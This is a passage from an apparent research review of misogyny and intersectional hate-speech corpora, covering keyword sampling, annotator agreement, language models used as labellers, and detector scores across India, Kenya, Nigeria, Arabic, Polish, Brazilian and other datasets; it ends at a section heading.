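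Koch and colleagues put more work into their lists. They drew the first terms from earlier datasets, several of them English, then asked the language model Grok 4 for more terms in each country's languages. Three reviewers per country checked each term's meaning and current use, and suggested missing terms. The final 1,530 entries include Nigerian Pidgin, Sheng (a Kenyan slang that draws on Swahili and English), mixtures of Hindi and English, hashtags and emojis.

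Only about half of the entries occur in the comments that Koch and colleagues collected: 64% for India and 37% for Kenya and Nigeria. Some of the difference is probably because India supplied 1.6 billion of the 1.7 billion comments. Even so, a term that never appears in 80 million Nigerian comments is unlikely to be common on YouTube. Local review seems to have been better at removing wrong terms than at confirming that people use the rest.

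For each country, they drew 1,500 comments with the keyword list, taking at most 20 per keyword so that common words did not dominate. They drew another 1,500 at random from all the country's comments, and 200 from comments that contain no listed word. These samples are called strata.

Two-thirds of the keyword-sampled comments refer to gender in some way, compared with 30.3% of random comments in India, 23.8% in Kenya and 35.0% in Nigeria. Comments labelled gender-negative, meaning they use gender in a hostile or stereotyping way, are much rarer, at 2.5% of random comments in India and 9.2% in Nigeria.

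At a rate of 2.5%, a random sample of 1,500 Indian comments contains about 38 gender-negative ones. The full Indian set contains 631, so more than 90% came from outside the random stratum, presumably nearly all through the keyword list. The list therefore still determines most of what a detector can learn about abuse in India. Koch and colleagues do not report how many gender-negative comments in the random stratum contained a listed word. Anyone with the released comments and lists could calculate this figure, which would show how much the lists miss.

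The prevalence figures cover comments on each country's 5,000 most-subscribed channels, whose audiences are partly foreign, so they are not estimates for Kenyan or Nigerian internet users in general.

Some teams search by person as well as by word. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023), in *The Uli Dataset*, asked Indian activists and researchers for slurs, but also collected tweets from accounts that often post abuse, and replies to prominent women. A reply can be abusive without containing any listed slur. They scored all 1.3 million tweets with models trained on older hate-speech corpora, then sampled from each score band to select about 8,000 each in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. For Hindi and English, they took 1,000 tweets from each of the four middle bands, where the models were least sure, and 400 from each extreme.

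The activists had asked for Indian English to be treated as a separate language, since it mixes in words from other Indian languages. But the team filtered tweets by Twitter's language labels, so a tweet that was half Tamil and half English could have ended up in either set, or in neither.

Searching by topic is another way to collect comments without relying on slurs. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, searched YouTube for topics such as marriage, women's work, dress and inheritance. They picked 68 videos with Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan speakers and downloaded all 77,603 comments. The resulting corpus has 6,731 comments. Its non-sexist comments come from the same arguments as the sexist ones, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising the topic.

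For the Chinese corpus in *SWSR*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used keywords to find 1,527 posts on Sina Weibo, then collected the 8,969 comments below them, whether or not those contained a keyword. They also compiled a lexicon of 3,016 abusive and gender-related terms, because an international hate-speech lexicon had only 39 terms in Chinese. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024) questions whether the keywords can keep up with changing sexist speech. *Cracking the Code* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a catalogue of coded Chinese hate speech, which includes idioms, loanwords and characters that users split into their parts. One example mocks a woman as her mother's obedient child for quoting her mother on the size of a dowry.

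In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) built a corpus of 896 Brazilian Portuguese texts, half of them misogynistic. They scraped 614 posts from X using word lists from MonitorA, a project on attacks against Brazilian women in public life. They also relabelled 461 texts from an older corpus of offensive language, and later added 81 harmless texts from it to balance the classes.

Because of this procedure, the source of a text is a clue to its label. The scraped posts tend to be misogynistic and the older corpus supplies most of the harmless texts, so a detector can score well partly by recognising where a text came from. Passos and colleagues released the source of every text and recommend training a model to guess it, to test how serious the problem is, but they did not run this test themselves.

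The Polish corpus was collected without keywords. Its 867 comments come from Facebook threads about a single media controversy over a well-known woman, and nearly half are misogynistic or stereotyping. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* argues, plausibly, that such threads contain implied hostility that keywords would miss. But one celebrity's critics have their own themes, so the corpus cannot show how Polish users attack a politician or a woman who is not well known.

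### What counts as misogyny

The definition of sexism matters as much as the search, and it is harder to translate. In an Egyptian comment from Bazaid and Zubiaga's corpus, one woman tells another that the hijab is a religious duty, not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators marked the comment as not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model given the same definition, marked it as sexist.

Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist and two fine-tuned Arabic models got right. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 "not sexist". Another 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. The annotators distinguished advice from comments that policed how women dress or behave, which they marked as sexist. The model often failed to make this distinction.

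GPT-5.6 Terra might have been right by the Swedish definition. *BiaSWE* defines misogyny to include control of women, celebration of traditional gender roles and the belief that feminism has gone too far. The same sentence could therefore be labelled misogynistic in one corpus and harmless in another without anyone having made a mistake. A developer who merged the two corpora would train a detector on contradictory labels.

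The intended use of a corpus also shapes its definition of abuse. Arora and colleagues were building a browser tool that hides abuse from the person receiving it. The activists they interviewed were not worried about hiding too much, and wanted to catch posts that platform rules allow. During training, annotators kept disagreeing because each imagined a different recipient for the same tweet. The team therefore asked whether a post is gendered abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender, and separately whether it is gendered abuse when not directed at such a person. A third question asked whether the language was explicit or aggressive.

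Passos and colleagues wrote a sequence of questions for annotators of the Brazilian corpus. Annotators first rule out friendly uses of harsh words, since Brazilian fans sometimes insult artists affectionately. They then decide whether the text is offensive, whether its target is a woman or women in general, and whether gender is the reason for the offence. An insult aimed at a woman for some other reason counts as toxic but not misogynistic. The last step is difficult, and annotators split two to one on an exclamation calling a woman silly.

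The Polish scheme separates misogyny, which requires hostility, from stereotyping, which does not. The two can be hard to tell apart. The scheme's own example of stereotyping is a comment, adapted from a familiar saying, that you can take a village woman out of the cowshed but not the cowshed out of her. This reads as contempt for her origins as much as for her sex.

Koch and colleagues first ask whether a comment refers to gender at all, even through a word like "she", and then whether the reference is negative, positive or neutral. This separates a remark about football from a defence of women's rights, which most corpora put in the same "not sexist" class. Among the randomly sampled comments that were gender-related and had an agreed stance, 67% were neutral, 18% negative and 16% positive. Sexism that seems kind always counts as negative, as does a Nigerian film fan's remark that a "hard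 man no dey cry".

The negative class in GENDIS includes hostility towards men and rigid ideas of masculinity, and the guidelines list "Men are trash" as an example. The dataset's 1,868 gender-negative comments therefore cannot all be treated as misogynistic, and someone who wants a misogyny detector for Kenya would have to relabel them.

### How far annotators agree

Koch and colleagues recruited three annotators per country, all nationals of that country. The annotators read each comment without seeing the video or the surrounding discussion.

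| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: does the comment refer to gender? | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Alpha: stance | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Alpha: both levels combined | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Gender-related comments with no majority on stance | 14 of 1,470 | 42 of 1,350 | 306 of 1,623 |

The Nigerian annotators often agreed that a comment referred to gender but disagreed about what the reference meant. Examples include "big boy", "man must hustle" and an Igbo phrase meaning "good woman", any of which can be a description, a compliment or a stereotype. Koch and colleagues treat these disagreements as evidence that the norms themselves are ambiguous.

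Gaps in the annotators' language knowledge may also have contributed. The three Nigerian annotators reported speaking English, Hausa and Yoruba, but not Igbo, which appears in 7% of the Nigerian comments. They could use translation tools, but these are unlikely to reveal whether people use a compliment as a put-down. Igbo can explain only part of the problem, since it appears in about 224 of the 3,200 comments, fewer than the 306 splits. The Indian annotators also had only partial knowledge of some languages in their sample, including Tamil (11% of comments), and they agreed the most.

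Speed may also have mattered. Each annotator worked for 10 to 12 hours, according to the paper. If that covers all 3,200 comments, each comment took an average of 11 to 14 seconds, which left little time to translate.

Agreement in the Uli corpus is lower still on its central question, whether a post is gendered abuse when directed at someone of marginalised gender. The activists' alpha was 0.26 for English, 0.31 for Hindi and 0.41 for Tamil. Arora and colleagues expected disagreement and do not treat it as failure. But most posts (6,035 of the 7,638 in English) had only one annotator, and those posts form the training set. With an alpha of 0.26, another activist would often have labelled an English post differently.

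The Brazilian annotators agreed much more, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.79. Bazaid and Zubiaga report 0.53 for their Arabic corpus. The mix of posts affects both figures, so the difference does not show that misogyny is clearer in Brazil. Passos and colleagues found that their annotators disagreed mainly over quoted speech, irony and remarks that may or may not concern a woman's gender. If they had kept only unanimous cases, the corpus would have been smaller and more explicit, and every detector would probably have scored higher on it. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, an earlier Algerian corpus contains only unanimous cases.

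### Language models as labellers

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled every comment in the Polish corpus, and an expert decided only where they disagreed. After the expert's corrections, 446 comments were labelled neutral, 377 misogynistic and 44 stereotyping. As a check, the expert labelled 100 random comments without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79 and Grok-4.3 on 73.

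*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* also reports very high agreement between GPT-5.5 and the final labels. That comparison is partly circular, because whenever the two models agreed, their answer became the final label. If both models misread a comment in the same way, it never went to the expert. The check on 100 comments could have shown how often that happens, but the paper reports only how well each model agreed with the expert separately. I would therefore treat the Polish labels as somewhat less reliable than the word "expert" suggests.

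Language models can also select which posts people label. Passos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort their 614 scraped posts, and it discarded 259 as neutral. Nobody has checked how many of those were misogynistic. Posts in the scraped part of the corpus had to pass both the word list and Gemini, so coded or ironic abuse is especially likely to be missing. Bazaid and Zubiaga used a model for the same purpose, but more carefully. They oversampled comments that Llama 3.1 had predicted to be sexist, but still took 58% of their sample from the other comments.

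The harm a model does as a labeller or a filter depends on whether it mostly raises false alarms or misses sexist comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one of three annotators considered sexist, and that false alarms made up 71–86% of its errors. As a filter, such a model would miss few sexist comments, and human annotators could correct its false alarms. If it were the only labeller, its labels for modesty advice would go into the corpus uncorrected, and every detector trained on the corpus would learn from them.

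The four Arabic-centred models in the study scored below the fine-tuned models, so language models built for a region are not necessarily better. One of the four, Fanar, gave a number above three for 958 of 1,347 comments when asked how many of three annotators would call each comment sexist.

### What detectors learn from these corpora

Koch and colleagues tested seven models on GENDIS: an off-the-shelf toxicity detector, two models they trained on the labelled comments, and four language models that received only a prompt with the definitions. The two trained models are XLM-R and SetFit, which learns from pairs of comments with the same or different labels and so needs less data. The scores are macro-F1, and the stance scores cover only comments that actually refer to gender.

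| Model | Refers to gender? | Stance | Stance, random stratum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| XLM-R, trained | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SetFit, trained | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 nano, prompted | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Every model was better at detecting references to gender than at classifying them. Supportive comments were hard to classify because they share vocabulary with abusive ones, for example when a Kenyan user condemns the killing of women. The toxicity detector identified no positive comments, but it was not designed to.

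Koch and colleagues conclude that a small model trained on local data can match a leading language model at a fraction of the cost. The table supports this for GPT-5.4 with a single fixed prompt and no examples, but it may not hold for newer models or better prompts. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than the best fine-tuned model (about 0.80 versus 0.77), though its lead shrank when its answers were combined differently.

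Scores are lower in local languages than in English. GPT-5 nano scored 0.62 on stance for English comments, 0.55 for mixed-language comments and 0.51 for comments only in a local language. SetFit, trained on local data, dropped less, from 0.71 for English to 0.65 for mixed and 0.62 for local-language comments. Mixed comments make up 32% of the Indian sample, 40% of the Kenyan and 30% of the Nigerian, so testing only in English would overstate how well either model works in each country.

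Koch and colleagues also trained SetFit on two countries and tested it on the third. Compared with training and testing within one country, the score for detecting gender fell from 0.84 to 0.75, and the score for stance from 0.70 to 0.47. A shortage of data cannot explain the drop, because the two-country models trained on 6,400 comments and the single-country models on about 2,560.

It is less clear which difference between the countries matters, because the datasets differ in language, slang, channels and annotators. The drop in detecting gender was largest for India, whose main local languages are largely absent from the Kenyan and Nigerian data.

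The Polish results show that a detector trained on general harmful content can also do poorly on misogyny in the same language. After training on 800 posts of general harmful content, HerBERT, a Polish model, scored 0.83 on that kind of content but 0.51 on the misogyny corpus. When trained on the misogyny corpus, it scored 0.76 there. A version built as a general safety filter scored 0.69 on the misogyny corpus without training on it.

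The Polish scores may be unreliable. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* lists 693 comments for training, 174 for validation and 174 for testing. That adds up to 1,041, more than the corpus contains, so some comments may have been in two sets. At 5% of the corpus, stereotyping would account for only about nine test comments, so the scores for that class mean little.

The table below compares the corpora. The best scores can't be used to rank them, because the tasks, the share of abusive posts and the definitions differ. For example, the Brazilian detector scored 0.83 on a test set in which half the posts were misogynistic. Passos and colleagues calculate that if 5% of posts were misogynistic, only 22% of the posts it flagged would be misogynistic.

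| Source | Posts | Labelled by | Agreement | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 9,600 YouTube comments | Three nationals per country | Alpha 0.77, 0.72, 0.47 | 0.84 (gender), 0.70 (stance) |
| Arora and colleagues | 23,266 tweets | 16 activists and researchers | Alpha 0.26 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.90, by language and question |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | 6,731 YouTube comments | Three native speakers per dialect | Kappa 0.53 | 0.81 |
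| Passos and colleagues | 896 texts, from X and an older corpus | Three non-specialists | Kappa 0.79 | 0.83 |
| *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* | 867 Facebook comments | Two language models, one expert | Models matched expert on 79% and 73% | 0.76 (two classes) |
| *BiaSWE* | 450 forum posts | Seven experts, two to four per post | Unanimous on 346 posts | None reported |
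| *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported for the labels | 0.86 |

### Release, and what is still missing

Passos and colleagues note that the first Brazilian corpus on hate speech against women appeared in a 2022 paper, but its data became public only in March 2025. A larger Brazilian corpus of about 21,000 tweets has a misogyny label, but all three annotators agreed on that label for just 29 tweets.

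Datasets increasingly show where annotators disagreed. Arora and colleagues, Koch and colleagues, and Bazaid and Zubiaga all released each annotator's labels, so other teams can study the disagreements in the Nigerian data instead of relying on a majority vote. Passos and colleagues mark whether each label was unanimous. Researchers have also shifted towards YouTube because its official API still gives free access to public comments. X began charging for basic access in 2023, and the Brazilian team had to scrape it.

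The most obvious gap is images and videos. The activists who advised Arora and colleagues said these make up a large proportion of the abuse they see, but none of these corpora contains any. Annotators also usually see a comment without its context, which hides sarcasm and the meaning of replies that depend on the post above. *BiaSWE* names this as a main difficulty. The Weibo corpus includes posts together with their comments, so researchers could use it to test how much context changes the labels.

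Coverage within languages is also limited. None of the Arabic sexism corpora that Bazaid and Zubiaga list is specifically Iraqi or Sudanese. They also note that having Egyptian, Saudi and Moroccan annotators label the same comments would separate differences in judgement from differences in what people post, but they have not yet done this. Among the corpora in the table, only GENDIS has a random sample large enough to estimate how common gendered hostility is, and only for popular YouTube channels.

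Even GENDIS, the best-documented corpus, has no separate label for attacks on combined identities. Under its guidelines, annotators count attacks that combine gender with caste, class, religion or ethnicity as gender-negative, so the labels don't show how many of the 1,868 gender-negative comments are of this kind.

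## How target identity is labelled, and where combinations are lost

Most corpora, like GENDIS, have no label for attacks on combined identities, though their forms differ in what else they record. Two invented posts show the differences:

- Post A: "Never put a Black woman on reception, she'll have an attitude with everyone."
- Post B: "That office hires too many women and too many Black people."

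Post A relies on the stereotype that Black women are angry, which people seldom apply in the same way to white women or Black men. Post B makes two complaints, and each would still make sense without the other.

| What the form asks for | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | Hateful | Hateful |
| One target | Race or gender, by vote | Race or gender, by vote |
| Every target that applies, from a list of boxes | Race, gender | Race, gender |
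| The target in the annotator's own words | "Black women" | "Women and Black people" |
| Every target, from a list that includes combinations | Black women | Women; Black people |

Both posts have the same boxes ticked. A search for posts with "race" and "gender" ticked would also find abuse of a Black woman only for her race, if annotators ticked "gender" because the writer called her "she". To test whether an attack depends on both identities, someone has to change one at a time and see whether the attack still works. The stereotype in Post A no longer applies if the receptionist is a white woman or a Black man.

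### What each form loses

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) shows how combinations are lost when annotators can choose only one target. Three crowdworkers labelled each of 4,999 tweets, and the majority decided the target. For 86 hateful tweets, about one in eight, the three workers gave three different answers and the target became "UNDECIDED". Carelessness explains part of this, since in 83 of the 86 one worker had answered "none", against the guidelines. But in 35 of the 86, one worker chose gender while another usually chose ideology or race. One such tweet attacked a politician as an old socialist and added a gendered slur, so both workers were right. When two workers chose race and one chose gender, the tweet was labelled "race", and the final label does not record the third answer.

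Tick-boxes let annotators choose more than one target, but the final label depends on how a team merges their answers. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) assigns a target to a post if at least half its annotators ticked it. If two of four annotators tick only race and the other two tick only gender, both targets reach half and the post is labelled "race, gender", although nobody recorded the combination. If one of three annotators ticks both, another ticks only race and the third ticks nothing, the post is labelled "race" and the combination that one annotator recorded is lost.

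Zaghouani and Biswas (2025) go further in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* and combine every target that any annotator named. This keeps the readings of a minority of annotators, but a double label may then mean that two annotators read the tweet differently.

The wording of the question also matters. In the corpus that Casula and Tonelli use, annotators marked whether a comment was "directed at or about" a group. One of their examples, a comment doubting that Black girls dream of a certain thing, is labelled not hateful, with gender and race as its targets. Because non-hateful comments also have target labels, researchers can check whether a detector wrongly flags harmless comments about Black women. Fayaz and colleagues recorded targets only for the hateful sentences in their Bangla corpus, which rules out that check.

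Free text preserves the most detail, but someone must later decide whether "hijabis" and "women in headscarves" are the same target before counting targets. Rahman and colleagues tried a more structured version, asking workers to highlight the words that showed the target or the abuse. The workers agreed on 95% of words, mostly because nobody highlighted them, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.07. This kappa slightly understates agreement, because the calculation treats posts with an implied target as having no highlighted words.

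### Which targets the corpora define and label

Yu and colleagues found that 314 of their 492 corpora (64%) mention at least one specific target group. Race appears in 188 corpora (38%), gender in 172 (35%), religion in 158 (32%), sexuality in 110 (22%) and political affiliation in 92 (19%). Class, disability, age and body image are rare.

The 35% for gender overstates how many corpora have a usable gender label. A corpus counts if its definition of hate mentions gender, or if its creators sampled or labelled posts with gender in mind. Yu and colleagues merged the two because they often could not separate them in the papers. They did separate them for 15 much-used English corpora:

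| Relation between defined and labelled targets | Corpora |
|---|---|
| Creators labelled exactly the targets they defined | 3 |
| Creators defined targets but did not label them | 7 |
| Creators labelled more targets than they defined | 2 |
| Creators neither defined nor labelled targets | 3 |

In the seven corpora of the second row, the annotation instructions often listed the target groups, but annotators only had to mark each message as hateful or not. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because target labels take extra time and money, and most competitions and benchmarks require only the yes-or-no label. The 15 corpora were a convenience sample, so the proportions may not hold for all 492.

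Yu and colleagues searched the hateful posts in these 15 corpora for words from a dictionary of identity terms to see which groups the posts concerned. Corpora with labelled targets contained more posts about those targets, while targets that creators had defined but not labelled were often scarce or absent. Yu and colleagues speculate that labelling keeps a team aware of its targets. It may also be that teams with a strong interest in a group collect more posts about it and label them.

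The dictionary found disability terms in 9% of hateful posts, the same share as for race, although few corpora mention disability as a target. People often use words for disabilities as general insults, so many of these posts may not be aimed at disabled people. The dictionary had the right target in 21 of 33 matches checked.

The most common target also differs by language. It is race in English, German, Portuguese and Italian corpora; gender in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English corpora; and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian corpora. If corpora from several languages are merged, most examples of misogyny may therefore come from Spanish and French, and most examples of religious hate from Arabic. A detector trained on the merged corpus could then perform badly on Arabic misogyny, even though the corpus covers both Arabic and misogyny.

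The corpus by Zaghouani and Biswas shows how little a gender category guarantees. It has 10,000 Arabic tweets, of which annotators marked 6,036 as hateful or offensive. These carry 6,927 target labels:

| Target | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology, sports and similar | 1,992 | 28.76% |
| Other | 1,975 | 28.51% |
| Origin, ethnicity or country | 1,815 | 26.20% |
| Religion or sect | 936 | 13.51% |
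| Social class or profession | 171 | 2.47% |
| Gender | 21 | 0.30% |
| Appearance, disability or wealth | 17 | 0.25% |

Under Yu and colleagues' method, this corpus would count as covering gender, although it has only 21 such examples. As with the Tigrinya posts in *AfriHate*, the gap may come from how the tweets were collected rather than from the speakers. The team selected tweets mainly with general tools for detecting offensive language, sentiment, adult content and spam, and some gendered insults may have been labelled "other". The reliability of the target labels is also unclear. The abstract reports an agreement of 0.71 for targets, but the body of the paper says the team did not measure it.

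Zaghouani and Biswas report an F1 of 0.69 for their best model at identifying targets. With a fifth of the tweets set aside for testing, the test set would contain about four gender labels, so the score is almost no evidence of how well the model identifies gender as a target.

Including a group in a corpus's definition of hate speech isn't enough for a detector to recognise hate against it. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) trained two models on each of six popular English corpora and tested them on short, obvious examples of hate. They expected at least 80% accuracy on whatever a corpus's definition included. Models trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus missed much of the hate against target groups in general, although its definition names several. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers trained on hate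 against particular groups struggle with hate against others, so examples about other groups are a poor substitute for missing ones.

### The arithmetic of small cells

Labels for combinations would not be enough on their own, because a typical corpus contains very few such posts. In the 15 English corpora that Yu and colleagues searched, 22% of hateful posts contained gender terms and 9% contained race terms. If a new corpus had 2,000 hateful posts with the same shares, and the two kinds of term occurred independently, about 40 posts (2,000 × 0.22 × 0.09) would be expected to contain both. A test set made from a fifth of the corpus would have about 8 of them.

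Suppose a detector catches 4 of those 8. Its measured recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 78% by the Wilson method, or 16% to 84% by the more cautious exact method. A detector whose true recall is 75% would catch 4 or fewer about one time in nine. So a researcher who found 50% recall for attacks on Black women and 75% for attacks on women in general could not tell whether the detector performs differently on the two groups.

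| Posts about both in the test set | 95% interval if half are caught | Hateful posts needed in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% to 78% | 2,000 |
| 41 | 35% to 65% | 10,400 |
| 92 | 40% to 60% | 23,000 |

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Women of colour in public life may attract abuse for both their gender and their race, which would raise the overlap. But in a set of hateful posts, any post that has nothing to do with gender must be there for some other reason, often race or religion, which tends to push the overlap below what independence predicts.

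Random sampling yields far fewer examples of combined attacks. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, searched an existing representative sample of 45,000 Kenyan posts and found only 17 cases of gender-based abuse. If one in ten of those also attacked the woman's ethnicity, there would be about two examples.

Generated posts can help train detectors. Casula and Tonelli started from 1,000 real posts and added about 30,000 synthetic ones, some written by models that were told which group to mention. F1 improved by more than 10% for several less common targets (origin, religion and disability), though simple methods of altering existing posts often worked better than generative models. This does not enlarge the test set, and a test made of generated posts would mostly measure how well the detector recognises the generator's output.

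### Corpora that label combinations

Yu and colleagues note a shortage of work on intersectional targets and say that only a small portion of the 492 datasets label them, but they don't give a number. The three described here take quite different approaches. A few teams have also collected examples of misogynoir, and the next section covers how detectors perform on it.

In *Inters8*, Spada, Lai and Patti (2023) built an Italian corpus around one woman. They watched episodes of 23 television programmes and listed 17 public figures likely to attract both misogyny and another kind of hate. They then chose the case with the most tweets, an aid worker who came home as a convert to Islam after kidnappers freed her in May 2020.

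The 1,500 tweets were sampled after retweets and near-duplicates had been removed. For each tweet, three annotators from a team of twelve answered separate yes-or-no questions about misogyny, xenophobia or racism, and Islamophobia. When a tweet had at least two of these, they also recorded which one prevailed. The majority decided each label.

Spada and colleagues report that 222 tweets had two or more of the three labels. The full breakdown follows from their totals:

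| Labels on the tweet | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Misogyny only | 104 |
| Islamophobia only | 118 |
| Xenophobia or racism only | 36 |
| Misogyny and Islamophobia | 105 |
| Misogyny and xenophobia or racism | 23 |
| Islamophobia and xenophobia or racism | 38 |
| All three | 56 |

Of the 288 misogynistic tweets, 184 (64%) also had another label, so a corpus that recorded only misogyny would have missed the other labels in most of them. Misogyny and Islamophobia occur together in 161 tweets, compared with about 61 expected if the two were independent. The overlap is large partly because the team selected a woman whom people were attacking over her religion, so it is weak evidence of how often the two combine elsewhere.

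The question about which kind of hate prevailed is less convincing because it brings back the forced choice between race and gender that Crenshaw criticised, and it has no good answer for Post A. Annotators' agreement on it was low (Fleiss' kappa 0.33). Islamophobia prevailed in 91 of the 222 tweets, misogyny in 59, and xenophobia or racism in 30. The other 42 have the value "absent", which could mean that neither kind prevailed or that the annotators had not individually seen two kinds. Because Spada and colleagues took the majority on each label separately, a tweet can count as both misogynistic and Islamophobic when only one of its three annotators marked both.

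They also compared the woman's return with those of three Italian men who had been kidnapped, two of whom had also converted to Islam. In the first week after each return, Twitter users produced 237,031 interactions about her and between 546 and 2,206 about each man. This comparison is close to the test of changing one identity at a time, and Spada and colleagues take it to suggest that misogyny matters. But the figures count all interactions, including supportive ones. Her return also came amid a row over an alleged ransom and during a lockdown, when social media use was high. The comparison therefore supports a role for gender but cannot show how large it was.

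*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus of 41,255 English entries, 54% of them hateful, built over four rounds. In each round, trained annotators wrote posts designed to fool a detector, and the team retrained the detector on the results. The priority targets included Black women, Black men, Indigenous women, Asian women and Muslim women, each listed separately. According to the notes published with the data, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (2021), an entry can also have several targets. An annotator could therefore label one post "Black women" and another "women" and "Black people". Apart from free text, no other design described here records that difference.

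The combined labels are hard to use. Annotators recorded no targets in the first round, which supplied 7,197 of the 22,262 hateful entries. Vidgen and colleagues publish counts only for the ten most common targets, from Black people (2,278 entries) to Arabs (410), and none of the ten is a combination. If the list counts each label separately, no combination has more than 410 entries, which leaves at most about 41 in a test set made from a tenth of the data.

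A combined label also shows only which groups an entry names. In the second round, some annotators reused stock sentences and changed only the identity, partly to make sure they covered every group. Vidgen and colleagues then banned these templates. An entry that fills a template with "Muslim women" gets the combined label, but the insult would read the same with any other group. Because the annotators invented the posts, the corpus also reflects what they knew about abuse. Of the 20, 70% identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as having two or more ethnicities. Studying hateful websites in the later rounds should have helped, but the annotators may still have missed forms of misogynoir that Black women would recognise.

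The public version of **Measuring Hate Speech** contains 39,565 English comments from 7,912 annotators. It has eight broad target groups, such as gender and race, and 42 subgroups within them. Searching for comments ticked "Black" and "women" is more precise than searching for "race" and "gender" because it leaves out comments about, say, white women and Asian men, but Posts A and B would still look the same.

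Its size helps with the small-cell problem. Casula and Tonelli counted 9,046 hateful comments after merging the labels, and race and gender are the most common targets. But researchers who use the corpus often discard detail about the targets. Casula and Tonelli worked only with broad groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, used 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of raters had agreed on a single target identity. That is a sensible way to get clean data for the study, but it also tends to remove comments like Post A, where some raters will see race and others gender.

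### Objections to finer labels

**Cost.** Rahman and colleagues paid $4,930 for three labels on each of 9,667 tweets, or about 51 cents a tweet. About 14% of the tweets in their final set were hateful, so each hateful tweet cost about $3.60 to find. At that price, the 23,000 hateful posts needed to measure recall to within ten points for one combination would cost about $84,000.

The label itself costs far less. Annotators would need to answer an extra question, such as "Would this attack still work if the target were a man?", only for posts with two boxes ticked. In the corpus of 2,000 hateful posts, that means 40 posts and about $20. The cost objection therefore applies mostly to searching for rare posts, and it gives little reason to leave the question off the form.

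There are cheaper ways to find such posts, but each has a drawback. Inters8 contains 222 combined cases in 1,500 tweets because it concentrates on one person, so its vocabulary comes from a single controversy. Writing posts to order, as Vidgen and colleagues did, avoids the search but requires trained writers, whom they paid £16 an hour. *Mapping Multiclass-Targeted Hate Speech in Online Discourse* (2026) instead relabels an old corpus, HatEval 2019, which covers hate against immigrants and women, and adds finer categories for the targets. Relabelling avoids the cost of collecting posts, but it can find only the combinations that the original search caught.

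A combination is at least as hard to label as its parts. If a majority vote catches 80% of the misogyny and 80% of the racism in a corpus, and its misses are independent, it will catch both in only 64% of the posts that contain both. In Inters8, annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.49 for misogyny, 0.53 for Islamophobia and 0.32 for xenophobia or racism. Some of its 222 combined cases are therefore probably mislabelled, and others are probably missing.

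Finer labels do not always lower agreement. Zhang and colleagues had annotators choose a broad type of harm and then a narrower one. Between the two choices, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for Arabic and from 0.47 to 0.62 for Swahili, but fell from 0.53 to 0.45 for French. The researchers think annotators found the narrower choice easier once they had agreed on the broad one. Alpha on the simpler question of whether a post was gendered was only 0.40 in Arabic, against 0.66 in French and 0.55 in Swahili. If annotators disagree this much about whether gender is involved, removing the finer categories would not make the data reliable.

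Low agreement is a good reason to publish each annotator's answers and treat the counts as rough, but a weaker reason to omit the label, because the identity combinations then disappear from the data.

Finer labels can compromise privacy by narrowing down whom a post is about. A post labelled "gender" could target any of thousands of people, but one labelled with a religion, an ethnicity and a profession, in a language with few speakers, may point to one woman. Spada and colleagues removed user names and links from the tweets in their corpus, but everyone who opens the annotated version knows whom it concerns, because it was designed around a single target. Synthetic posts largely avoid this problem.

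The label may also assign a religion or sexual orientation to a real person who has not disclosed it, and European data-protection law treats both as sensitive information. Defining the label as the identity that the post attacks, whether or not the target has it, would partly address this. Inters8 similarly counts abuse of Italians for their closeness to foreigners as xenophobia.

Annotators face a similar risk. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) describes releasing annotators' demographic details in 40 subgroups. Researchers need such details to study whether members of a group read abuse of that group differently from other people. The risk is small with thousands of anonymous crowdworkers, but with three annotators from one country, a few demographic details could identify each of them to colleagues.

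## How detectors perform when race, religion or caste combines with gender

A detector can miss abuse aimed at Black women, and it can also flag harmless posts that Black women write. The evidence on these two errors comes mostly from separate studies with different weaknesses. Testing for missed abuse requires labelled attacks on Black women, which are scarce, and the main test relies on 162 tweets. Measuring wrongful flags requires knowing who wrote each post. Twitter data does not include an author's race or gender, so researchers have guessed both from the wording.

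### Abuse that detectors miss

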